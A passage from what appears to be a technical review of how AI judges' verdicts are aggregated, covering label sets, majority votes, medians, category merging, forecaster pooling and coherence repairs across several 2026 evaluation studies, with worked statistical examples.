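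In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested the effect of adding a "conflicting" label. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence and human verdicts. The dataset labels 150 of them as conflicting, and the evidence clearly supports or refutes another 100. The panel was Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and the single judge in the table is Haiku. A one-sided verdict is either "supports" or "refutes".

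| Labels and combining rule | One-sided verdicts on conflicting claims | "Conflicting" verdicts on conflicting claims | Correct verdicts on clear claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels, single judge | 84.0% | Not available | 84% |
| Three labels, majority vote | 88.7% | Not available | 95% |
| Four labels, majority vote | 18.7% | 77.3% | 78% |
| Four labels, one "conflicting" vote is enough | 10.0% | 89.3% | 67% |

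With three labels, the panel gave a one-sided verdict on 88.7 percent of the conflicting claims. Adding a fourth label for conflicting claims reduced that to 18.7 percent. However, the panel also applied the new label to 17 of the 100 clear claims, and its accuracy on the clear claims fell from 95 to 78 percent.

The label is only part of the explanation. The four-label prompt also listed four situations that call for "conflicting", included an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three examples, all with the verdict "conflicting". Xu later tested four newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with the same prompt and with a neutral one that only named and briefly explained the four labels. The judges gave one-sided verdicts on 21 to 48 percent of the conflicting claims with the original prompt, and on 59 to 64 percent with the neutral one.

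If the newer judges would behave like the older panel when given three labels, adding the fourth label without instructions would lower the rate by roughly 25 points, and the instructions would account for the rest of the drop. This estimate is rough because Xu gave the newer judges only four-label prompts, but it suggests that defining a label can matter as much as offering it.

The same model can give different verdicts on the same prompt. When Xu ran the open model gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services, its verdicts differed on 22 percent of claims, and its rate of one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims was 48 percent on one service and 39 percent on the other. Such variation could explain differences of ten points between judges, but it is far too small to explain the panel's drop of 70 points.

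The correct labels are uncertain. Two reviewers who applied the same written rules to 20 claims chose the same verdict for only ten, and they never both judged the same claim to be conflicting. The percentages therefore measure departures from the dataset's labels, which other careful readers might dispute.

### What a majority vote discards

A majority vote can override a judge who labels a claim "conflicting". With four labels, the panel gave 28 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, and complete votes exist for 27 of them. All three judges favored the same side in 14 cases. In the other 13, one judge declined to take a side and was outvoted two to one. One such claim was that waving the British flag will result in arrest for breach of the peace. One judge voted "conflicting" because of special circumstances in Northern Ireland, but the other two voted "refutes", which became the panel's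 verdict.

Voting also prevented some one-sided verdicts. On 36 conflicting claims, only one judge gave a one-sided verdict, and the panel did not adopt it. Judging by the voting records, the average panel member gave one-sided verdicts on about 24 percent of conflicting claims, so voting improved the rate by lowering it to 18.7 percent. With three labels, voting had raised the rate from the single judge's 84.0 percent to 88.7 percent.

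Both results follow from the arithmetic of voting. If three judges vote independently and each gives a one-sided verdict with probability $q$, the majority does so with probability

$$3q^2-2q^3.$$

This is higher than $q$ when $q$ is above one half and lower when it is below. Adding the label moved most judges to the other side of one half, so the same voting rule went from strengthening the error to weakening it. The formula gives 93 percent for a $q$ of 0.84. The panel's actual figure was lower, as expected if its members tend to make the same mistakes.

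The increase from voting did not appear in Xu's second dataset, VitaminC-Mixed, which combines a supporting and a refuting passage for each conflicting claim. With three labels, a single judge and the panel both gave one-sided verdicts on 77 percent of these claims. Adding the fourth label again lowered the panel's rate, this time to 30 percent.

To keep minority warnings, a developer can let a single "conflicting" vote block a one-sided verdict. On AVeriTeC, this rule lowered the rate of one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims from 18.7 to 10.0 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on clear claims from 78 to 67 percent. Pooling each judge's probabilities for all four labels would also keep some of the information lost in a vote.

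Some judges can detect a conflict but still choose a one-sided label. In a new session without any verdict labels, Xu asked the newer judges whether there was material evidence both for and against the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra said yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. They quoted evidence for both sides each time. They said yes for only 8 and 12 percent of the clear claims they had judged correctly. The other two judges failed a check on whether this question reliably measured what they had noticed.

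The answers from GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 often depended on whether conflict had its own question or was one of four options. The separate question also directed their attention to both sides of the evidence, so the change in options may not be the only cause of the difference.

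## Reanalysis of recorded scores: merging categories and changing the combining rule

Unlike a new scale or new labels, a reanalysis keeps the judges' answers and changes only how they are grouped or combined. Merging two categories, or taking a majority vote instead of a mean, can reverse a verdict or a ranking.

### Means and cut-offs

Suppose three judges rate an output 4, 4 and 1 on a five-point scale, and a developer requires a mean of at least 4. The mean is 3, so the output fails. If the developer instead counts each rating of 4 or more as a pass and takes a majority vote, the output passes by two to one. The mean depends on how low the third rating is, but the vote depends only on whether it is below 4. The third judge may have noticed a serious problem that the others missed, or may be harsh, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

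Neither the mean nor the majority vote is always stricter. With three judges and a cut-off of 4, the mean never passes an output that the majority fails, because the best ratings such an output can get are 5, 3 and 3, which average 3.67. At a cut-off of 3 it can, since ratings of 5, 2 and 2 average 3 although two of the three judges would fail the output.

The choice of cut-off can also reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose system X scores 3 on each of four outputs, and system Y scores 5, 4, 1 and 1. X has the higher mean, 3 against 2.75. X also wins at a cut-off of 3, where all four of its outputs pass and only two of Y's do. At a cut-off of 4, two of Y's outputs still pass, but none of X's do. The table gives the share of outputs at or above each level, and adds a system Z with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 3.

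| System | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Y | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.75 |
| Z | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% | 3.75 |

On a scale from 1 to 5, the mean is 1 plus the four shares in the row. For Y, that is 1 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.25 = 2.75. The mean therefore weights all four cut-offs equally, while a pass rate uses only one.

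### Rankings that no cut-off can reverse

With equal weights, the step from 3 to 4 counts as much as the step from 1 to 2. A developer might instead count the five levels as 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9. The order of the levels is the same, but X now averages 3 and Y averages 4.75, so Y wins.

To see which rankings are safe from this, let $v(k)$ be the value given to level $k$, and let $S(k)$ be a system's share of outputs at level $k$ or higher. The system's average value is

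$$v(1)+\sum_{k=2}^{5}\bigl(v(k)-v(k-1)\bigr)\,S(k).$$

Each step $v(k)-v(k-1)$ is positive if higher levels are worth more. If one system's $S(k)$ is never lower than another's, its average can't be lower either, whatever the sizes of the steps. Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance, and Z has it over both X and Y.

The condition is also necessary. If Y has the larger share at or above some level, as it does against X at level 4, then a cut-off at that level favors Y, and so does any rescaling that makes the step up to that level much larger than the others. Merging neighboring levels only removes a column from the table, so it can turn a safe lead into a tie but never into a loss.

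A developer can check this in a few minutes with recorded scores, but if there are only a few outputs, the observed shares may not reflect how the systems would perform on new ones.

The check must also use the panel's combined scores, since these decide the ranking. Suppose three judges each give pass/fail verdicts on ten outputs from each of two systems, P and Q. All three pass the same seven of P's outputs. Each judge passes six of Q's outputs, but they disagree about which ones, so nine outputs get two passes each and one gets none. Every judge gives P the higher pass rate, 70 percent against 60. By majority vote, however, Q ranks higher, with 90 percent of its outputs passing against 70 percent of P's.

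### Votes split among several faults

As in the earlier vote among seven judges, counting each fault as a separate option can decide the result. If two of five judges choose "correct" and the other three each name a different fault, "correct" wins the four-way vote, but it loses three to two if the faults count as one option.

"Correct" has 40 percent of the votes and the faults together have 60 percent, however finely the list divides the faults. A vote share is a linear pool in which each judge puts a probability of 1 on one option, so it has the marginalization property. The inconsistency comes from picking the option with the largest share, because splitting the faults lowers the share that "correct" has to beat.

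Panels of three have a version of this problem too. If one judge says "correct" and the other two name different faults, the vote is a three-way tie, and the tie-breaking rule decides the verdict even though two of the three judges think the output is faulty. Treating "correct" as the basic event avoids both problems, because votes for "correct" are first counted against votes for all faults combined.

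### Required criteria, one at a time or together

A similar conflict arises when an output must meet several criteria. Suppose it must answer the question and cite a real source.

| | Answers the question | Cites a real source | Meets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each criterion, the output passes both. If each judge first decides whether the output meets both criteria and the panel then votes on that, the output fails two to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. With three required criteria, an output can pass every criterion by two to one even though all three judges would reject it, because each judge finds a different criterion unmet.

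One reason to vote criterion by criterion is that judge 2 and judge 3 have different objections, and two judges reject each one. If the judges are usually right about single criteria, the majority is probably right to reject both objections. But if each criterion takes some judgment and a mistaken release would have serious consequences, a developer may not want to release an output that most of the panel would hold back. Either procedure is reasonable as long as the developer chooses it before seeing the votes.

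Averaging avoids the conflict when the score is the share of criteria met. In the table, four of the six answers are "yes", so the score is 0.67 whether the developer averages over judges or over criteria first.

### Medians

Rescaled medians, like those that Metaculus uses, can change when outcomes are merged. Medians lack the marginalization property even before rescaling. Suppose three judges give these probabilities for an output:

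| | Acceptable | Minor fault | Serious fault | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Judge 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Judge 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The medians for the two faults add to 0.20, but the median for "either fault" is 0.60. Rescaling the medians to sum to 1 would raise "acceptable" from 0.40 to 0.67 on the longer list and leave it at 0.40 on the shorter one.

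When scores have several components, the result can also depend on whether the components are averaged before or after taking the median across judges. Suppose three judges score a memo on facts and on legal issues, giving (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.3). The median for each component is 0.3, so averaging the medians gives 0.3. Averaging each judge's two scores first gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, with a median of 0.5.

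### Mean against median in a legal benchmark

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares means and medians on real scores. In the benchmark, 26 language models act as lawyers, interview a simulated client and write a memo. Three AI judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) check the interview and the memo against lists of facts, questions and legal issues. The benchmark uses the median of their scores.

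The researchers recalculated the scores using the mean instead of the median. They report 168,383 three-judge observations, although the counts in their table add up to 195,451. The table below shows the difference between the mean and the median for five of the measures.

| What the judges score | Average difference | Share differing by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered in the memo | 0.037 | 27.3% |
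| Necessary questions asked | 0.061 | 50.3% |
| Facts treated correctly | 0.035 | 25.9% |
| Legal issues addressed | 0.066 | 51.3% |
| Claims supported by the interview | 0.037 | 28.7% |

For three scores $l\le m\le h$, the mean minus the median is $(l+h-2m)/3$. The mean and median are equal when the outer scores are equally far from the middle one, and they differ by at most a third, as with 1, 1 and 0. The larger differences for questions and legal issues therefore mean that one judge was more often far from the other two on those measures.

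The benchmark ranks the systems being judged, but Zhang and colleagues report only differences between scores and no second ranking. The ranking might hardly change, even though the average difference is about 0.04 and the models in sixth to tenth place on the leaderboard are within 0.02 of each other on the main score. The differences on single cases could cancel out over hundreds of cases, or they could raise or lower every system's score about equally.

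The ranking is more likely to be distorted because the benchmark doesn't use the same combining rule for every system. A judge does not score models from its own vendor, and when only two judges remain, the benchmark takes their mean. Eight of the 26 systems come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they normally get the mean of two judges, while the other 18 get the median of three. Suppose the three judges would give the same memo 0.60, 0.60 and 0.30. A system from another vendor gets 0.60, but a system from the same vendor as one of the judges that would give 0.60 gets 0.45. The reanalysis covers only cases with all three judges, so it doesn't measure this effect.

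Zhang and colleagues defend the median as the equivalent of a majority vote for continuous scores. The two are equivalent when every score is 0 or 1, but not necessarily when scores are shares of a checklist. If each of three judges finds a different one of three items missing, every judge's score is 0.67, and so is the median, but a majority vote on each item would give 1.00. The result can also depend on whether the components are averaged before or after taking the median. The published main score equals the average of its two published components, which suggests that the benchmark takes the medians first. The reanalysis averages each judge's components first.

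### Three verdicts merged into two

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently large effect of merging categories. The benchmark tests how well AI judges grade language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. A judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, such as whether the model chose the right tools. A program also grades each answer by comparing it with a reference solution, and a judge's score measures how close its verdicts are, on average, to the program's.

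The researchers then merged the three verdict levels into two and ranked the six judges again. The figures below are for judges that could see the reference solution.

| Judge | Score with three levels | Score with two levels | Verdicts of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 87.6% | 94.7% | 15.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 95.4% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 94.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.8% | 96.6% | 28.2% |
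| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 97.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 90.0% | 12.2% |

The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.03, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Gemini came last both times, and the order of the other five nearly reversed. When the researchers instead kept three levels and changed the weights of the four criteria, the correlation stayed at 0.83 or higher.

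However, the recoding used the program's grade. A judge's 0.5 became 0 if the program had given less than 0.5, and 1 otherwise, so every middle verdict counted as correct. A judge that always answered 0.5 would have had a perfect score. The two judges that used 0.5 most often, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B, gained the most and moved to the top. Verma and colleagues point out this inflation and conclude that benchmarks should keep the middle level. That may be good advice, but the test doesn't show the effect of an ordinary merge, which sends all the middle verdicts to the same side. There were also only six judges, so a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

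We can test an ordinary merge on one pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, using the paper's verdict counts. With three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), the two judges gave the same verdict about 70 percent of the time. Merging 0.5 with 0 raises their agreement to 73 percent, while merging 0.5 with 1 raises it to 97 percent.

Most of that jump reflects higher chance agreement. When 0.5 is merged with 1, at least 96 percent of each judge's verdicts are 1, so the two judges would agree about 95 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.23 with three levels and is about 0.3 after either merge. Raw agreement can therefore make a merged scale look far more reliable than it is.

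All these results concern the ranking of judges or the agreement between them. They don't show whether merging the verdicts would change which of the five tool-using models ranked best.

### A five-point scale cut in two

A merge can also make judges look more stable. *JudgeSense* tested 25 judges on two wordings of each question and on exact repeats. It measures how much more often a judge's answer changes when a question is reworded than when it is repeated. When judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points among the 19 that were consistent enough on identical questions to give a usable result.

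When the researchers merged 4 and 5 into "high" and the other ratings into "low", the drop was only 7.4 points. On average, the merge removed 58.6 percent of each judge's measured instability. Rewording had about three times as much effect on coherence as on yes-or-no factual questions before the merge, and about 1.3 times as much afterwards.

The merge was a sensible control, because a judge's ratings can vary in more ways with five options than with two. But this doesn't mean a developer can make a judge more stable by merging its ratings. If rewording changes 20 of 100 ratings by one point each, and five of those changes cross each of the four boundaries on the scale, then merging the ratings into two categories at any one boundary leaves only five changed verdicts. The measured instability falls by 75 percent, but the judge is as sensitive to wording as before.

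A rating that moves from $r$ to $r'$ crosses $|r-r'|$ of the four possible cut-offs, so the share of verdicts that change, averaged over those cut-offs, is the average movement divided by 4, the length of the scale. Merging the ratings into pass and fail hides the changes within each category and turns every other change into a full reversal. A developer who picks the cut-off with the fewest changes may only have found a place on the scale where few outputs lie.

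Most of the disagreements on coherence were shifts of one point, and *JudgeSense* acknowledges that a different cut-off would have removed a different share. The analysis measures how stable the judges are, but it doesn't rank the summaries, or the systems that wrote them, before and after the merge.

### Changes that pass/fail verdicts cannot show

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, shows that quality scores can change without changing pass/fail verdicts. Cole treats each verdict as the result of comparing an unreported score with a cut-off. In what Cole calls a stretch, every score moves away from the cut-off in proportion to its distance from it, so no score crosses the cut-off and no verdict changes.

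For example, suppose the scores on one criterion follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 0.5 above the cut-off, so that 69 percent of outputs pass. Stretching the scores by a factor of 1.5 puts the mean 0.75 above the cut-off and raises the standard deviation to 1.5. The pass rate is still 69 percent, because it depends only on the mean's distance above the cut-off divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 in both cases.

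A middle grade makes the stretch detectable. If outputs less than one unit below the cut-off get the middle grade and worse ones get the bottom grade, the stretch raises the share of outputs with the bottom grade from 7 to 12 percent. If the mean is $\mu$, the standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the two cut-offs are $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the grade shares determine $(\mu-\tau_1)/\sigma$ and $(\mu-\tau_2)/\sigma$. Their difference is $(\tau_2-\tau_1)/\sigma$, which determines $\sigma$ because the cut-offs are fixed. Any stretch therefore changes the grade shares. Cole proves the same for several criteria at once, assuming that the scores jointly follow a normal distribution.

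Cole checked the result with scores from one judge, which graded answers to mathematics and science problems on seven criteria. Stretching any single criterion by a factor of 1.5 did not change the distribution of pass/fail verdicts on either set of problems. With three grades, the same stretch moved between 2 and 11 percent of the probability from some combinations of grades to others. A statistical test using both known distributions would have detected each of these shifts from 1,024 outputs at least 96.5 percent of the time.

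These stretches were artificial. Cole also looked for cases where ordinary training had produced a harmful change that the verdicts could not reveal at all, and found none. Extra grades have limits too. In another constructed example, two models got exactly the same pattern of grades even though their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Scores can rise on every criterion because the answers are better or because their style impresses the judge, and no finer scale can show which.

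The paper doesn't rank judges or systems. It matters most when the verdicts are used as rewards to train a model, because training can change the answers in ways that a pass rate doesn't measure.

### Whole rubrics, single criteria and rounded labels

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges that read one criterion at a time with judges that read a whole rubric at once. This resembles the choice between voting on single criteria and voting on the whole, but the researchers ran the judges again eight days later rather than reanalyzing recorded scores. The judges gave a separate verdict on each criterion both times, so the comparison concerns how they answer, not how a panel combines their answers.

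The study covered about 5,000 verdicts per judge, on material ranging from student essays to chatbot replies about health. The researchers sent about a tenth of the whole-rubric requests twice to measure ordinary variation.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between single criteria and whole rubric | Verdicts that differ when the same whole-rubric request is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
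| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% |

So more than half of the apparent effect could be ordinary variation. On the requests the researchers repeated, changing the format accounted for an extra 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points respectively, and a change to the models during the eight days could explain part of that. Accuracy rose about as often as it fell. Only two of the 27 changes were clearly larger than chance would produce, and both were gains of about 6 points on essays by language learners. The study compares judges with human graders and does not rank the writers or systems judged.

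Rao and Callison-Burch reanalyzed recorded verdicts in two other ways. They combined several judges by taking the median, which was never reliably more accurate than the best single judge. They also changed how they combined the human ratings of the essays. The human label was the mean of the raters' scores, rounded to a whole level, and nearly 47 percent of the means were exactly halfway between two levels. When the researchers rounded those means up, Perplexity's Decider, a decision model like Jev, appeared to grade the essays 0.46 levels too low. The difference was 0.23 levels when they used the unrounded means, and it almost disappeared when they rounded the halfway cases down.

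## Tests of remedies: more evaluators, joint questions and corrected scores

Rao and Callison-Burch's reanalysis showed that using more judges does not guarantee better grades. This is expected when judges make the same mistakes, because combining their grades does not cancel those mistakes.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose every evaluator's answer contains a shared tilt of $b$ and a separate error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the separate errors are independent, the average of $n$ answers has an expected squared error of

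$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Adding evaluators shrinks only the second term, which comes from their separate errors. With a tilt of 0.05 and separate errors of about 0.10, the typical error is 0.11 for one evaluator and 0.06 for nine, but it stays above 0.05 for a panel of any size. The lean towards equal shares, which λ measures, is such a tilt, so averaging does not remove it.

The separate errors are rarely independent, because evaluators tend to go wrong on the same cases. If any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average is only as precise as the average of

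$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators. As the panel grows, this effective number approaches $1/\rho$ and never passes it.

Linear pooling does offer one guarantee. Let $d(p)$ be the distance from a set of answers $p$ to the nearest coherent set. Then

$$d\Bigl(\sum_i w_ip_i\Bigr)\;\le\;\sum_i w_i\,d(p_i),$$

so the pool is never further from coherence than its members are on average. To see why, replace each evaluator's answers with the nearest coherent ones. The weighted mean of coherent answers is itself coherent, and its distance from the pool is at most the average distance that the evaluators' answers moved. Mathematicians call a function with this property convex.

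For example, suppose two judges' probabilities for three exclusive outcomes sum to 1.20 and 0.90. These totals are off from 1 by 0.15 on average, but the judges' averaged probabilities sum to 1.05, which is off by only 0.05. Opposite leans, like those of Haiku and Gemini, can therefore help a panel. If the totals are instead 1.20 and 1.10, the pool is off by 0.15, which equals the judges' average error and is worse than the better judge's.

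The inequality also applies when the same evaluators answer under two different lists, so a linear pool's gap between the lists is at most the average of its members' gaps. Averaging log-odds separately for each event does not guarantee this, because it can produce incoherent results even from coherent evaluators.

### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main dataset, MNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391. The effective number of judges was therefore 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, and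 it would not exceed about 2.6 however many similar judges were added.

The table adds three other datasets. The last column shows results for simulated judges with the same error rates on easy, medium and hard items, but with independent errors.

| Dataset | Task | Effective judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Relation between sentences | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
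| SNLI | Relation between sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | Better of two explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | Better of two answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison unfairly favors the best single judge, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify it. The gap between the panel and the last column is harder to dismiss. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or by error rates estimated from their votes, closed at most 11 percent of it. Using judges from different developers did not help much either. The three most correlated pairs of judges on MNLI each came from two different developers.

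Some of the correlation may come from ambiguous items, where a judge can be marked wrong for taking a reasonable minority view. But even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.67.

The judges also shared a bias toward "contradiction". All nine were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, and about half of their mistakes there were verdicts of "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5 percent of items. Voting cannot remove a shared bias. When all nine judges gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Kohli reworded the prompt and reversed the order of the labels, which barely changed the correlation, but did not merge or split the labels.

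Correlated errors do more damage when a system adds log-odds than when it averages them. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, added the log-odds of pairs of models that had debated a question. If two models agree and each is 80 percent confident, the sum of their log-odds corresponds to 94 percent. That would be right if their evidence were independent, but the combined confidence was too high. Multiplying the sum by a discount between 0 and 1 improved calibration without changing any answers. The size of the discount can be estimated from the effective number. If the log-odds follow a normal distribution and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the correct discount is $1/(1+(n-1)\rho)$.

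### Pooling recent forecasters

The results are more encouraging for forecasting. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weaker AI forecasters can match a stronger one. The study used 70 forecasters from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world forecasting questions, and sorted them into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered the same questions. It combined 1,121 pairs, leaving out the strongest forecaster in each group. It fitted the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

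| Combining rule | Groups where at least one pair matched the strongest | Pairs that matched the strongest | Pairs within 5% of its Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fitted weights | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 65.1% |
| Log-odds, fitted weights | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 41.7% |
| Linear, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 30.8% |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 33.5% |

The first column makes every rule look better than it is, because a group has about 70 pairs on average and counts as a success if any one of them succeeds. The second column better shows what a developer could expect from a pair chosen without hindsight. Larger teams added little: with fitted linear weights, the number of successful groups was 12 for teams of three and 11 for teams of four or five.

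With equal weights, linear and log-odds pooling performed about equally well. Linear pooling with fitted weights clearly performed best, but its weights don't have to sum to one, so it isn't a linear pool in the usual sense. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 0.4, and both forecasters give an event a probability of 0.50. The rule then gives 0.45 to the event happening and 0.45 to it not happening, which adds up to only 0.90. The result therefore depends on how the question is worded, even if both forecasters are coherent. The fitted log-odds rule doesn't have this problem.

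Peng and colleagues scored yes-or-no questions one at a time, so their main experiments don't test regrouping. ForecastBench could support such a test because some of its questions concern combinations of events. For instance, the pooled probabilities of "rain in both cities" and "rain in City A but not in City B" should add up to the pooled probability of rain in City A.

### Finding a bias that the judges share

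Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that studying how judges' scores vary together can fail to reveal a shared tilt. In their model, the scores depend on quality and on something irrelevant, such as length. If the two vary in the same way across answers, an analyst who sees only the scores can't tell which pattern of agreement reflects quality, even with unlimited data.

One remedy is to change an irrelevant feature of an answer, for example by shortening it without changing its claims, and have the same judges score both versions. Differences between the scores reveal the bias. The method then reduces the parts of the scores that respond most to such changes and chooses weights that make the panel less sensitive to them.

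On 11 of 12 datasets, Shin and Sala's method was more accurate than all the other combining methods they tested, using panels of 11 or 20 small open models. The largest gain was on Yelp reviews, where the average error fell from 0.69 to 0.51 points. The method needs some labeled examples to select the rewrites and settings. Shin and Sala varied formatting, length and the order of candidates. Changing the list of outcomes while keeping the case fixed would be another intervention of the same kind.

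### Making answers coherent

If a judge's probabilities don't sum to one, a developer can replace them with the nearest coherent set. The result depends on how the developer measures nearness. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2018) compares two measures. Minimizing squared distance adds the same amount to every probability. Minimizing the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence gives ordinary rescaling, which multiplies every probability by the same number.

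In his example, two experts consider whether the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019. Amira gives "yes" 0.5 and "no" 0.1, while Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6. With weights of 0.4 for Amira and 0.6 for Benito, the combined probability of "yes" depends on how the probabilities are corrected to sum to 1, how they are pooled, and which step comes first.

| Pool and repair | Repair first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|
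| Linear pool, equal additions | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Linear pool, rescaling | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal additions | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic pool, rescaling | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second row differs because Benito's answers sum to 0.8 and Amira's to only 0.6. If the developer pools before rescaling, Benito's larger total raises his effective weight from 0.60 to 0.67. Rescaling first removes this advantage. Pettigrew proves that the order never matters for a linear pool with equal additions or for a logarithmic pool with rescaling, but can matter for the other two combinations.

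Equal additions are an exception because they can make a probability negative. Answers of 0.90, 0.30 and 0 sum to 1.20, and subtracting 0.067 from each makes the last one negative. If the developer then raises negative values to zero, the order can matter again.

Regrouping gives a reason to prefer rescaling scores to shifting them all by the same amount, even for a linear pool. Suppose a judge gives "acceptable" 0.60 and each of two faults 0.30, for a total of 1.20. Subtracting the same amount from each score to bring the total to 1 lowers "acceptable" to 0.53. If the developer first merges the two faults, the excess of 0.20 is divided between two outcomes instead of three, and "acceptable" falls to 0.50. Rescaling gives 0.50 both times. A developer who rescales each judge's answers and averages them with fixed weights therefore gets the same result before and after a merge.

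Some panels also have missing answers. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* generalizes linear averaging to experts who are incoherent or answer only some of the questions, and reports competitive results on real forecasting data. The method might suit a panel whose judges saw different lists.

### Coherence without better accuracy

Asking for every outcome in one prompt takes less computation, and it nearly eliminated incoherence in Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return test, whereas averaging five runs barely reduced it. But many questions arrive one at a time, and Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster for these. For each question, it generates a logically related one, such as the negation, and puts both to GPT-4o-mini. It then finds the coherent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model's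 answers, and returns the one for the original question. It can also repair its own output in the same way.

The table shows results on news questions after four rounds of repair with negations, paraphrases or the expected-evidence check, which compares an event's probability with its average over two cases. Lower scores are better.

| Score | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence |
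|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence: negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Incoherence: paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Incoherence: expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Incoherence: an event and its parts | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| Incoherence: all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Each repair improved the forecasts' results on the check it targeted. However, the negation repair made the forecasts less accurate and doubled their incoherence on the check closest to regrouping, which compares forecasts for an event and its parts. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the gains don't reliably extend to other checks or to accuracy.

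The expected-evidence repair looks like a partial exception, since it lowered the average incoherence on all ten checks and slightly improved the Brier score. But the better score may have little to do with coherence. Repairing a paraphrase means averaging the log-odds of two answers, and the expected-evidence repair also uses several answers, so both repairs may benefit simply from averaging.

A repair can make a model's answers more coherent but make its answer to the original question less accurate. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 0.70 and its negation 0.60, and the event happens. The repair changes these to about 0.555 and 0.445. The total squared error over the two questions falls from 0.45 to 0.40, but the error on the original question rises from 0.09 to 0.20, because the repair moves that answer towards the 0.40 implied by the worse answer. The user sees only the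 answer to the original question.

The negation repair can also break sums that were correct. Suppose the model gives two exclusive parts of an event 0.10 each and the whole event 0.20, but gives each of the three negations 0.70. After the repair, the parts have 0.18 each, for a total of 0.36, but the whole has 0.25. Using all ten checks would avoid relying on a single check, but it takes 49 model calls per question. Paleka and colleagues estimate that four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

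### Pooling whole score distributions

Ratings allow other remedies. A judge that answers "4" may have been nearly certain, or may have considered 3 and 5 almost as likely. *JudgeMoE*, the logarithmic pool of six small judges, keeps this information because it pools whole distributions before calculating an expected score. Liu and colleagues train a small neural network on human ratings to set the judges' weights for each item. The network's inputs include each judge's probabilities and how spread out they are.

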